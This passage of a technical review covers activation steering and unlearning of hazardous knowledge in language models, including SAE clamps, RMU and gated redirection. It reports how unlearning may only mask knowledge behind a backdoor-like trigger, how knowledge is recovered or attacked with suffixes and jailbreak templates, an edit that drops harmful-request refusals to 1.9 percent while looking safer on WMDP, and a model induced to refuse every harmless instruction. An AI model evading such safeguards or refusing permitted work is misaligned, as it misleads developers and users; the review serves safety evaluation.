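Along the loop, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighboring days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Each path's score is the total distance of its outputs from a second curve, fitted to the model's natural output probabilities. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times lower for the curved path than for the straight one.

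The fitted curve passes through the average activation for each day along the way, so we would expect the model to answer with those days. The researchers also ran a more informative test in the other direction. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation loop. For weekdays, the loop explained the resulting paths with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

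Similar problems occur with quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and the model learned to continue the sequence. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 toward 700 produced an average of 500 at the halfway point, but the predicted numbers were much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the original.

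Unlike weekdays and numbers, refusal and politeness have no known order that a researcher could fit a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore maps activations into a space where polynomial curves become straight lines. It adds a vector there, maps the result back, and restores any part of the original activation that the mapping lost. In artificial data, its advantage over ordinary steering grew with curvature. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from the data without concept labels.

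### A generative model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (February 2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to learn what natural activations look like without assuming flat directions or a known curve. They trained it on one billion residual stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text.

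Training mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the real activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − z₀ from the mixture and t, and that prediction is the direction in which to step to remove noise. Correcting an edit takes four steps:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each coordinate to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
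3. Mix the result with noise, using t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, then undo the rescaling.

The noise hides fine detail, which the network fills in from what it has learned about real activations. A higher t lets the network correct more but preserves less of the edit.

The unit that outputs −4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones illustrates the trade-off. If an edit sets it to 9, the rescaled value is 1.6, and the mixture is 0.8 plus half a random number. A perfect denoiser returns 6 when the mixture is above zero and −4 when it is below, so it would return 6 about 95 percent of the time. If a weaker edit raised a singular subject's value from −4 to 2, the denoiser would return −4 about 42 percent of the time, canceling the edit. Full activations spread information over thousands of coordinates, which should make the outcome less random, but the correction still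 depends on a guess about which parts of an unusual vector were intentional.

Luo and colleagues checked what the network had learned by generating 50,000 activations from pure noise and measuring their Fréchet distance from real ones:

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
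| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The SAE had the easier task because it started from real activations. The generated activations are still clearly closer to the floor than the SAE's for the 1B model, but their lead is much smaller for the 8B model. These distances measure how closely the network's activations match real ones as a group, not whether any particular corrected edit is natural.

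The steering experiment used 500 randomly chosen SAE directions in Llama 8B. A judge model scored each output for fluency and for how well it matched the feature's description. Across a range of steering strengths, the corrected edits expressed the concept better at the same fluency. In one example, plain SAE steering toward scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about determining a method, while the corrected version produced a readable sentence about official testing methods.

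The improved trade-off is good evidence that unnatural activations cause some steering failures, because a correction that merely weakened every edit would work no better than lowering the steering strength. It doesn't show how many failures they cause, since a network trained on a billion activations may also add fluent content of its own. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

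### Corrections that involve training

A researcher can also train an edit to stay near natural activations from the start. Grant and colleagues do this for learned subspace patching with what they call a counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should change an activation from "two red squares" to "three red squares". They average natural activations for three red squares, call the result h_CL, and penalize the patched activation ĥ for differing from it:

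½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The loss changes only which directions the patch copies, and leaves the model's weights alone.

They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates, 16 noisy ones and ten classes. Ordinary training gave an EMD of 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates, and the new loss gave 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 percent with both. The new loss also did better when they learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across their runs, differences in EMD accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

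That last result suggests that closeness to natural activations has practical value, at least in a simple setting. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, adding the original version of the loss with a small weight reduced the EMD without lowering accuracy. However, the method needs labels for every variable, and its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' own small circuit, for example, the average of two class-A states counts as class B. They also state that a smaller distance does not eliminate hidden pathways.

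The most invasive correction retrains part of the model. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) replaced one MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but computes the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. They trained the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector toward corrigibility. The goals were for the steered model to prefer corrigible answers and respond to harmful requests as the original unsteered model does, and for the new model to behave normally without steering. They then froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector, and fitted ordinary steering methods to the transcoder's features.

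For the Gemma models, whose transcoders use JumpReLU, the edit to a feature value z is

z → max(z + αv, 0)

This rules out negative values, but an edit can still leave a feature at a value between zero and its threshold, which its activation function would never produce. The Llama transcoder uses a version of TopK that permits negative values, and the edit can activate more than k features. Such values matter less here than in an ordinary dictionary because the transcoder was trained on similar edits, although the later layers were not.

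The table shows results on harmful requests from three datasets that the researchers did not use in training. All figures are percentages. Preference is the average probability of the corrigible answer.

| Model and steering vector | Unsafe answers, original MLP | Unsafe answers, transcoder | Preference, original MLP | Preference, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trained for corrigibility only | 42.5 | 14.4 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
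| Gemma 3 12B, trained for corrigibility only | 35.0 | 12.9 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for corrigibility only | 20.4 | 15.4 | 74.1 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of averages | 25.8 | 14.4 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with safety protection | 17.4 | 16.5 | 80.8 | 80.2 |

Without steering, the original models gave unsafe answers to 11.4 percent of requests (Gemma 4B), 10.9 percent (Gemma 12B) and 17.2 percent (Llama). The transcoder therefore removed nearly all of the risk that steering added on the Gemma models. The Llama results are mixed. A vector that already had safety protection gained almost nothing, and the difference of averages lost a little of its intended effect.

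Yu and colleagues did not measure how natural the edited activations were, so the improvement may come entirely from training the model to stay safe under steering. Some of the increase in preference scores also came before any steering. In Gemma 3 12B, installing the transcoder alone raised preference from 73.2 to 78.2 percent. This may not matter to a developer, but a researcher would be studying a different model from the original.

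### What a corrected edit can still get wrong

A correction can make an activation look natural by undoing part of the edit. Researchers should therefore measure the intended effect after the correction and compare it with the effect of a weaker, uncorrected edit. They should also run the correction on unedited activations. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the diffusion method to models that predict protein sequences and found that the correction alone shifted the properties they wanted to steer. They subtracted this shift before reporting the effect of steering in each direction.

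An activation can also be natural but wrong for its context. Suppose the prompt asks what day comes two days after Monday, and an edit followed by a correction produces a typical activation for Friday. Every distance in the table of measures could be zero, and the answer would still be wrong. The network that Luo and colleagues trained cannot prevent this because it receives only the noisy edited activation. They suggest also giving it the original activation.

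Moving activations back toward their normal range along a direction does not guarantee that the model's behavior will recover. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions. In Qwen 3 32B, stronger steering smoothly moved the activations' projection back toward the usual Assistant range, but the judge's score for the visible behavior did not recover and tended to fall slightly. The experiment tested only four strengths, including zero, at one layer, so it provides little evidence about other settings.

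Finally, the diffusion model corrects each token separately, so its corrections can contradict each other. In a sentence about dogs, it could return a typical plural activation at the noun and a typical singular one at the verb, and attention would then combine the two. A model of several tokens at once might detect the mismatch, and Luo and colleagues list building one as future work.

The protein experiments show that correcting activations at single positions may not improve the finished output. Hinjos and Urcelay changed a tenth of each protein's positions in each of 30 rounds. One correction made a steered activation typical again. But when they ran the finished sequences back through the model, those made with the correction were no more typical than those made without it, and a structure predictor's confidence in how they would fold was no higher. The researchers attribute this to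 how much of each protein they changed, and expect changing fewer positions to preserve more of its structure.

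## Removing hazardous knowledge by editing activations

A developer removing hazardous knowledge from a model has less reason than most people who edit activations to keep them in their normal range. It may be enough that the model writes nonsense whenever a user asks about dangerous biology. But nonsense is poor evidence for a developer who also wants to report that the knowledge is gone.

The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and researchers also run MMLU to see what else the model has lost. Each WMDP question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25 percent. A model's score should fall to about 25 percent whether it has forgotten the biology or still knows it but can no longer process the question.

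### One feature and one question

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran the experiment that later work with SAEs builds on. They used two instruction-tuned Google models with about 2 billion parameters each, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. Gemma-2b-it answered 44.0 percent of the biology questions correctly, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. Farrell et al. therefore kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options.

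Their main example is feature 9163, from a dictionary for layer 9 of gemma-2b-it. It is active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest value was 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP biology text and 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text. They clamped the feature to a fixed value only where it was active. They tracked the effect on one question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. The correct answer was A.

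The table shows how far each clamp moves the activation opposite to the feature's direction (assumed to have length 1) for a token where the feature is at its maximum and one where the feature's value is 2.

| Clamp | Distance moved from 10.88 | Distance moved from 2 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.88 | 2 | None, with A still above 99% |
| −5 | 15.88 | 7 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | 20.88 to 25.88 | 12 to 17 | A weakens and C gains |
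| −20 | 30.88 | 22 | C above 99% |
| −30 | 40.88 | 32 | Still C |

The dictionary never outputs a negative value, so the feature's lowest possible value is zero. Ablating the feature from its maximum to zero covers about a third of the distance to −20 but changes nothing noticeable, so the whole effect comes from pushing the feature below its range.

Scores on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop until the clamp value reached −30. The loss on web text stayed very small up to −20, then rose by several orders of magnitude, though it remained low in absolute terms. Between roughly −20 and −30, then, the answer had flipped and little else appeared to have changed. Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. These either had no effect or changed the answer with large side effects, whereas clamping the biology features changed it with small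 ones.

That is respectable evidence of a targeted effect. It is much weaker evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

### Why zero might fail and −20 succeed

Other features may hold part of the knowledge. A dictionary of about 16,000 features can divide evolutionary biology among many of them, and ablating one leaves the rest. A negative clamp on feature 9163 also lowers the activation of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If this explanation is right, the clamp does remove knowledge, but it needs an out-of-range value because it has to suppress several features at once.

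Some of the knowledge may also be in the reconstruction error. Farrell and colleagues describe their edit as adding a multiple of the feature's direction, which leaves the error in place. The error can be substantial. Replacing gemma-2-2b-it's activations with reconstructions from the public dictionaries they used raised the prediction loss by 0.89.

Alternatively, the feature may never have held the answer. A feature for natural selection marks a topic, while the fact about bats could come from later MLPs that respond to many cues. Ablating the feature would then do little, and setting it to a large negative value might simply disrupt those MLPs. Even if later layers normally use the feature, they may barely respond to the small shift from ablation because of the plateaus around natural activations.

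On the bat question, the feature was active mainly on the text of answer A, the correct one, so the clamp distorted that option more than the wrong ones. The model may therefore have rejected A because it could no longer process the text correctly, rather than because it had lost the knowledge. Asking the question without options would reveal this, but reordering them would not, because the distortion moves with the text.

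Under the clamp, the model got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing. But it gave C a probability above 99 percent, which a guesser would not do. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should lead to guessing, and replacing it with something else, which should lead to consistent wrong answers. They leave open which is easier or more desirable. A confident wrong answer is odd evidence for a developer's claim that a model knows less.

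The questions are also imperfect. In WMDP's biology set, the longest option is correct 42 percent of the time. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly under every ordering of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when the researchers deleted the question and left only the options. An edit can lower the score on such questions by disrupting how the model takes tests.

### A random direction in place of the feature's own

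To choose features for edits that clamp several at once, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each feature was active on hazardous biology text (the forget set) and on Wikipedia text (the retain set). They discarded features that were active on more than about 1 percent of the Wikipedia tokens, then chose the remaining features that were most often active on the biology text. In gemma-2-2b-it, clamping 10 features increased loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the model's weights, lowered the biology score by similar amounts. It reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions less than clamping did, but increased loss on web text more.

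The next experiment tested whether the features' directions mattered. In an SAE edit, the encoder determines which tokens to change, and the decoder supplies the direction of the change. The encoder may only have been detecting biology, in which case adding any large vector at those tokens would have lowered the score. The experiment kept the original features as triggers but clamped a randomly chosen feature whenever one of them was active.

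In gemma-2-2b-it, this lowered the biology score much less than the original directions did, and the loss on web text was higher. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the original ones.

Given the gemma-2b-it result, the score drop in that model is not evidence about what the chosen directions represent. Detecting the topic and disrupting the model would be enough to cause the drop, and the knowledge could still be intact. The gemma-2-2b-it result rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that any large vector would cause the drop. It does not show that the model lost the knowledge, because a vector along a biology direction might disrupt the processing of biology especially well.

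Farrell and colleagues do not explain why the models differ. The two tests used different layers, dictionaries and methods of choosing features. For gemma-2b-it, they kept features that, when clamped to −20, changed answers to biology questions without making the model miss any unrelated MMLU question. This favors features that are active on the tokens that matter for the biology test and hardly anywhere else. Such features detect those tokens very well, which could be why the direction no longer mattered. A small experiment that ran both selection methods on both models would settle this.

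*SAEBench* (2025) made the procedure a standard test of SAE quality. It scores a dictionary by how far negative clamps lower the biology score while unrelated MMLU scores hold steady. A dictionary can therefore rank well because its encoder detects biology reliably, regardless of what its directions mean. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) criticizes the original method for applying the same clamp in every context and for having large side effects.

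### Clamps of −300 and −500

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used much stronger clamps. At layer 7 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they chose features that were common in WMDP's hazardous biology text but rare in its safe biology text. In their first method, they clamped five of these features to −300, all labeled as relating to viruses, epidemics or respiratory health.

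The second method used ten such features only as triggers. When any of them rose above 0.05, the method clamped a different feature to −500. An automatic labeling system had associated that feature with refusal.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five features clamped to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature clamped to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

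The refusal clamp did best on the researchers' combined score for forgetting and retention. However, if the feature's label is right and negative values mean the reverse of positive ones, clamping it to −500 should make the model less willing to refuse. The feature also has no evident connection with biology, so the clamp resembles Farrell and colleagues' random-direction control with a larger push. Yet it lowered the biology score further than clamping the biology features did. This result is easier to explain as a detector combined with disruption than as removal of knowledge. The size of the clamp also supports that explanation, since a push that large can leave the rest of the activation much weaker after normalization.

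Khoriaty and colleagues also attacked the models by searching for a string of 32 tokens that would draw out the answer when added to a biology question. The attack worked to some extent on the unedited model, but the RMU model and the model with the refusal clamp both kept producing gibberish. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence of robustness, but note that they tried only one question and that stronger attacks have broken established methods. The gibberish is better evidence about what the model knows than the failed attack is, because a model that had lost only a few facts about virology should still be able to write a sentence about it.

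They also point out that the comparison with RMU favors their own method, because they trained RMU to preserve activations on Wikipedia text but chose their own features by contrasting hazardous biology with safe biology.

Both SAE experiments used models with about 2 billion parameters. *SAEBench* notes that larger models would allow tests on a greater variety of material.

### Training a model to misdirect itself

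RMU, introduced alongside WMDP, trains the weights of a few layers so that the model produces unusual activations on hazardous text. Nobody has to edit activations while the model runs, so there is no clamp for a user to switch off. But the layers after the trained ones keep their old weights and now receive vectors unlike any they were trained on.

The training loss has two parts:

L = average of ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

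Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model, both at one chosen layer. x_F is text from the forget set, and x_R is text from the retain set. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training. The first part pulls every activation on hazardous text toward the same point, cu, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were.

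Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, a chat model. With those settings, moving a retain-set activation by just 0.19 costs as much as leaving a forget-set activation 6.5 away from its target. (The direction is also less random than it sounds. Each coordinate of u starts as a random number between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.)

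They then worked out what the later layers do with these activations. Suppose training succeeds, so that every token of a hazardous prompt has the activation cu + ε, where ε is a small error. Let g stand for all the later layers, J for how strongly their output responds to small changes around cu, and W for the matrix that turns the result into logits. To a first approximation,

logits ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε

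They treat ε as random noise and conclude that the logits become random too, which should make the model less confident and its answers wrong or nonsensical. They checked this on 3,260 WMDP questions by recording the highest logit for each of 30 generated tokens. These values were lower and less spread out after RMU than in the original model.

The model's output on hazardous questions may be partly constant rather than random. The first term does not depend on the prompt, since c and u are fixed before training. If ε is small, the model should give much the same logits for every hazardous question. The narrower spread of logits is consistent with this. So is a result from Farrell and colleagues, whose RMU version of gemma-2b-it chose answer A on 62 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent before RMU. The earlier proof that very strong steering makes a model's output independent of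 the prompt describes a similar effect.

The constant term would also explain why RMU resists attacks that search for a harmful suffix. These attacks use gradients to estimate how swapping a token would change the output. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same activation, the gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. This would protect the model against this kind of search even if the knowledge were fully intact.

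The knowledge could survive in the small error ε. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who removed a single direction from an RMU model's activations and recovered a significant part of the lost knowledge.

### RMU needs long vectors

Dang and colleagues applied RMU to different layers of Zephyr-7B with the target activation length, c, fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onward. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them toward that value. In later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and training didn't change their length.

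They infer that c must exceed the natural length of the activations. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, therefore sets the target length to a multiple of each activation's original length, five in the reported results. Applied at layer 7, it lowered the biology score from 63.7 to 23.7 percent, while ordinary RMU lowered it to 28.8 percent. Adaptive RMU also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 55.0 percent.

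The extra length may help explain why the misdirection lasts. What later layers add has less weight in a longer activation, so these layers may still retrieve the relevant fact without changing the result much.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, object that RMU pushes all coordinates alike, including those that harmless text also needs. The overlap can be large. In WMDP's own data, 20.8 percent of single words and 5.5 percent of word pairs overlap between the hazardous biology texts and the safe ones. Their method weights each coordinate by its importance to the forget set relative to the retain set, and sets the target to that weight times a fixed sign and a constant. On Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia as the retain set, the gains over RMU were modest:

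| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Feature-selective version | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |

The new method is also less selective than its name suggests. Its loss gives any coordinate with an importance of zero a target of zero, so training pushes these supposedly irrelevant coordinates toward zero on hazardous text instead of keeping them at their original values.

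### One forget-set word in a harmless question

If RMU teaches a model to recognize hazardous text and scramble it, a stray word from that text might trigger the scrambling in a harmless question. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. If anything, this should make a history or law question slightly easier, because it replaces a plausible wrong answer with an absurd one.

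Accuracy dropped sharply instead. The reported accuracy reduction rate, relative to the original model, was 19.0 for RMU and 30.2 for Adaptive RMU. Methods that train a model's outputs directly, by making its usual answers to hazardous questions less likely, had rates between 27.8 and 58.4. So the weakness also affects methods that don't misdirect activations.

The paper compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, except that here the developer installs the triggers unintentionally. On this view, unlearning hides knowledge behind a trigger instead of erasing it. If the comparison holds, a longer target vector should also make the model more fragile. The paper's tests confirm this, with accuracy on the altered MMLU questions falling as c rose. This creates a tradeoff for RMU, because a larger c also lowers the WMDP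 score.

To fix this, they add a little random noise to the retain-set targets during training, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances on harmless text. This recovered 34.2 percent of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7 percent for Adaptive RMU, while WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores barely changed. They do not claim that the noise erases any knowledge.

### The choice of target vector

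If RMU works mainly through disruption, the choice of target vector should matter little. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting* that this holds for WMDP scores but not for the rest of the model's behavior. They changed the target from cu to the original activation plus c times a chosen direction, and compared random directions with directions for concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal.

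The most striking result came from Llama 3 8B, which they trained to misdirect hazardous text toward refusal and then tested on ordinary, harmless instructions:

| Target direction | Harmless instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Random | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Refusal | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |

A developer who checked only the two benchmarks would see almost no difference between the last two models, although one refuses everything. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", so some may have been confused answers rather than firm refusals. The instructions were unrelated to biology or hacking, so the retain set had not confined the change to hazardous text.

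The opposite edit, training the model to remove the refusal direction from its activations on hazardous text, is more worrying. It lowered the model's WMDP score to 38.4 percent, which makes the model look safer than the original on that benchmark, but it also lowered the share of harmful requests the model refused from 98.1 to 1.9 percent.

Other directions had milder effects. Aiming for truthfulness raised Zephyr-7B's score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test from 39.0 to 44.9 percent, while the score with a random direction was 38.4 percent. But random directions were not always neutral. After one run with a random target, Mistral 7B gave invalid answers for 93.2 percent of the positive film reviews it had to classify, compared with none before.

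Two further experiments help explain how the method works. In the first, the researchers drew a new random direction at every training step. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score barely moved, from 54.4 to 53.1 percent, whereas a fixed direction lowered it to 26.5 percent. They attribute this to the updates canceling out. A squared-error loss pulls the activation toward the average of its targets, and if the random directions are spread evenly, that average is the original activation.

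In the second, they added the concept directions to activations while the model ran, without any training. This changed how truthful the answers were, but WMDP and MMLU scores either did not change or fell together. Ordinary steering acts on every prompt. Training adds a way to distinguish hazardous text from other text, which the encoder provided in Farrell and colleagues' work.

Dang and colleagues concede that their methods may only mask knowledge. Masking seems more likely than removal, because many different vectors bring WMDP accuracy close to 25 percent.

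### A separate gate and a small rotation

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) completely separate the detector from the edit. Before deployment, they sort the forget set into clusters of similar documents and record the average activation for each cluster. When a prompt arrives, a small independent text encoder compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model runs unedited.

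If some are, the method averages their activations and removes the part that points along the average retain-set activation. It rescales the result to a typical activation length, giving v̂, and then edits the model's activation h:

h′ = (h − αv̂) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv̂‖

The last factor restores the activation's original length. If v̂ is as long as h and perpendicular to it, α = 0.3, the strength used for one Llama model, turns the activation by about 17 degrees. This changes the activation much less than a clamp at −500 does.

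On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, while MMLU fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 percent. The published RMU scores are 28.2 percent on WMDP cybersecurity and 57.5 percent on MMLU. A model can therefore score near chance without unusually long activations, and the length condition that Dang and colleagues found in 2024 may be specific to RMU's training. The new activations may still have unnatural directions.

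Turani and colleagues also ran a control on a different benchmark, in which a model must forget invented authors. They kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to decline the question. The model's answers still recovered 80 percent of the forgotten text by one measure of word overlap, compared with 50 percent under the rotation. On a forgetting score based on the probability the model assigns to the true answers, where higher is better, the instruction reached 0.13 and the rotation 0.68. So the rotation does more than make the model decline. The control didn't test other directions of rotation, though, and it leaves open whether a random rotation behind the same gate would have done as well.

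Results on the same benchmark suggest that the edit overshoots. Before unlearning, an attacker could tell almost perfectly which examples the model had trained on, because the model predicted them unusually well. Afterward, the model predicted the forgotten examples worse than examples it had never seen, which would not happen if it had never trained on them. An attacker who knows about the defense can therefore reverse the test and still identify the forgotten examples well above chance.

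Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the weights and that the method suits models whose weights the developer keeps private. Protection therefore depends on the gate, because any question it misses goes to the original model, which still contains that content. In their tests with the invented authors, the gate caught 86 percent of the questions it should have, and 74 percent when the researchers put those questions in common jailbreak templates.

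## Safeguards when the aim is to remove a dangerous capability

A developer who reports that a model has lost a dangerous capability needs evidence that the capability was removed and the model wasn't just disrupted. A WMDP score near 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, is not enough because a model would score that low in either case. Other tests can distinguish removal from disruption, provided the developer decides beforehand which results would count against removal.

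### Random directions with an equal effect

If pushing activations in random directions lowers a WMDP score as much as pushing them against a biology feature, the drop is no evidence that the model lost biology knowledge. Researchers usually give the random vectors the same length as the real one, but equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance. A vector of length 10 may barely affect the model in one direction and severely disrupt it in another.

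In August 2026, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched vectors by their effect on ordinary text instead. They studied a difference-of-averages vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They adjusted the strength c of every vector, real or random, until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount:

κ = average KL divergence between the unedited and edited predictions

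κ, which measures how much an edit disturbs the model, was kept between 0.09 and 0.11. For weak edits, κ ≈ ½c²s, where c is the length of the steering vector and s is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If s is 8 for one direction and 2 for another, the second vector must be twice as long as the first to disturb the model equally.

On 128 test questions, the real vector raised the score for the intended answer by 4.23. The researchers compared it with three sets of 320 random vectors:

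| How they drew the random vectors | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat the real one | Cosine with the real one of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| From the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| By scrambling the labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The labels were scrambled by flipping a coin for each pair of prompts to decide which activation to subtract from which. If the differences between paired activations mostly lie along one line, averaging them with random signs still gives a vector that points roughly one way or the other along that line. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the part along the line and the vector's total length shrink together. All four scrambled-label vectors that beat the real one had a cosine of more than 0.8 with it.

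Vectors from all directions had 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 percent, and reversing the real vector moved the score by −3.90. So the direction clearly matters, but many loosely similar directions have most of its effect. These figures cover one behavior at one layer of one model, and the researchers decided to analyze the cosines only after seeing the main results.

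Suppose matched random vectors lower a model's WMDP score from 60 to 50 percent, and a biology clamp lowers it to 27. Only the drop from 50 to 27 is evidence about the biology direction, and even it could reflect a disruption specific to biology rather than removal of the capability. If the random vectors also lower the score to 27, the test counts against the claim that the clamp removed the capability.

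An average can also hide questions that moved the wrong way. In the Qwen experiment, at least seven of the 128 questions moved by 1.5 or more against the intended direction. A developer should check whether an edit made any hazardous questions easier for the model to answer.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, show why comparing with the unedited model isn't enough. They steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories, and measured the share of each story's main events that changed a relationship between characters. As a control, they used one random vector of equal length. At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered that share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, although a judge model flagged at most one of its 100 stories as repetitive or degenerate. The random vector had changed the measured behavior without visibly damaging the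 text, but they tested only one such vector, so we can't tell how typical this is.

Their pilot with a Gemma model went worse. At the two highest strengths, steering toward relationship events and steering away from them both turned all 30 stories into degenerate text. Jung and colleagues scored such stories as zero, so the share fell by about 24 and 26 points in both directions. Someone who had tried only steering away would have thought it had worked. The random vector of equal length produced no degenerate stories, so someone relying on a control matched by length would have accepted an edit that had broken the model. A control matched by effect on ordinary text would probably have exposed the damage.

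### Answer formats and scores below chance

WMDP scores depend on which answer letter a model picks, and an edit can change that choice without changing the model's knowledge. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (August 2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If a vector carries the meaning "expected", it should favor whichever letter now stands for it, but if it carries the letter, it should still favor C.

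The table shows average shifts for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
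| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letter assignments, the vectors seemed to control meaning very well. After two of the reassignments, they pushed the models slightly away from the intended meaning. A component with 15.4 percent of the vectors' squared length produced 96.3 percent of their effect on letters. The researchers had found that component by looking for directions that shift the model's choice between letters.

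The pattern doesn't always hold. In a larger test that also varied the labels and the order of the rows, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On average, the four models also did so on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgments. The only way to tell which case applies to a given edit is to run the test.

To test a claim that a capability was removed, a developer can reorder the options, label them X, Y and Z, score the text of each answer instead of its letter, and ask the question without options. A model that has lost the knowledge should do badly in every format. If accuracy returns in one of them, or the model keeps favoring one letter whatever answer it stands for, the low score came at least partly from the format. Reordering alone can miss a problem, as with the question about bats.

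A score well below chance is also evidence that the capability has not been removed. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, guessing gives 25 percent with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a score of 15 percent would be about eight standard errors below chance. A model can avoid right answers this consistently only if something in its computation still distinguishes them from wrong ones.

Below-chance accuracy need not come from knowledge of biology. The longest option is correct so often that a model that tends to pick short answers would score below chance even without such knowledge. Testing the model on the options alone would reveal this tendency. Near-certainty about wrong answers is also a warning sign, as it was for the question about bats.

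### Free-text answers and harmless questions

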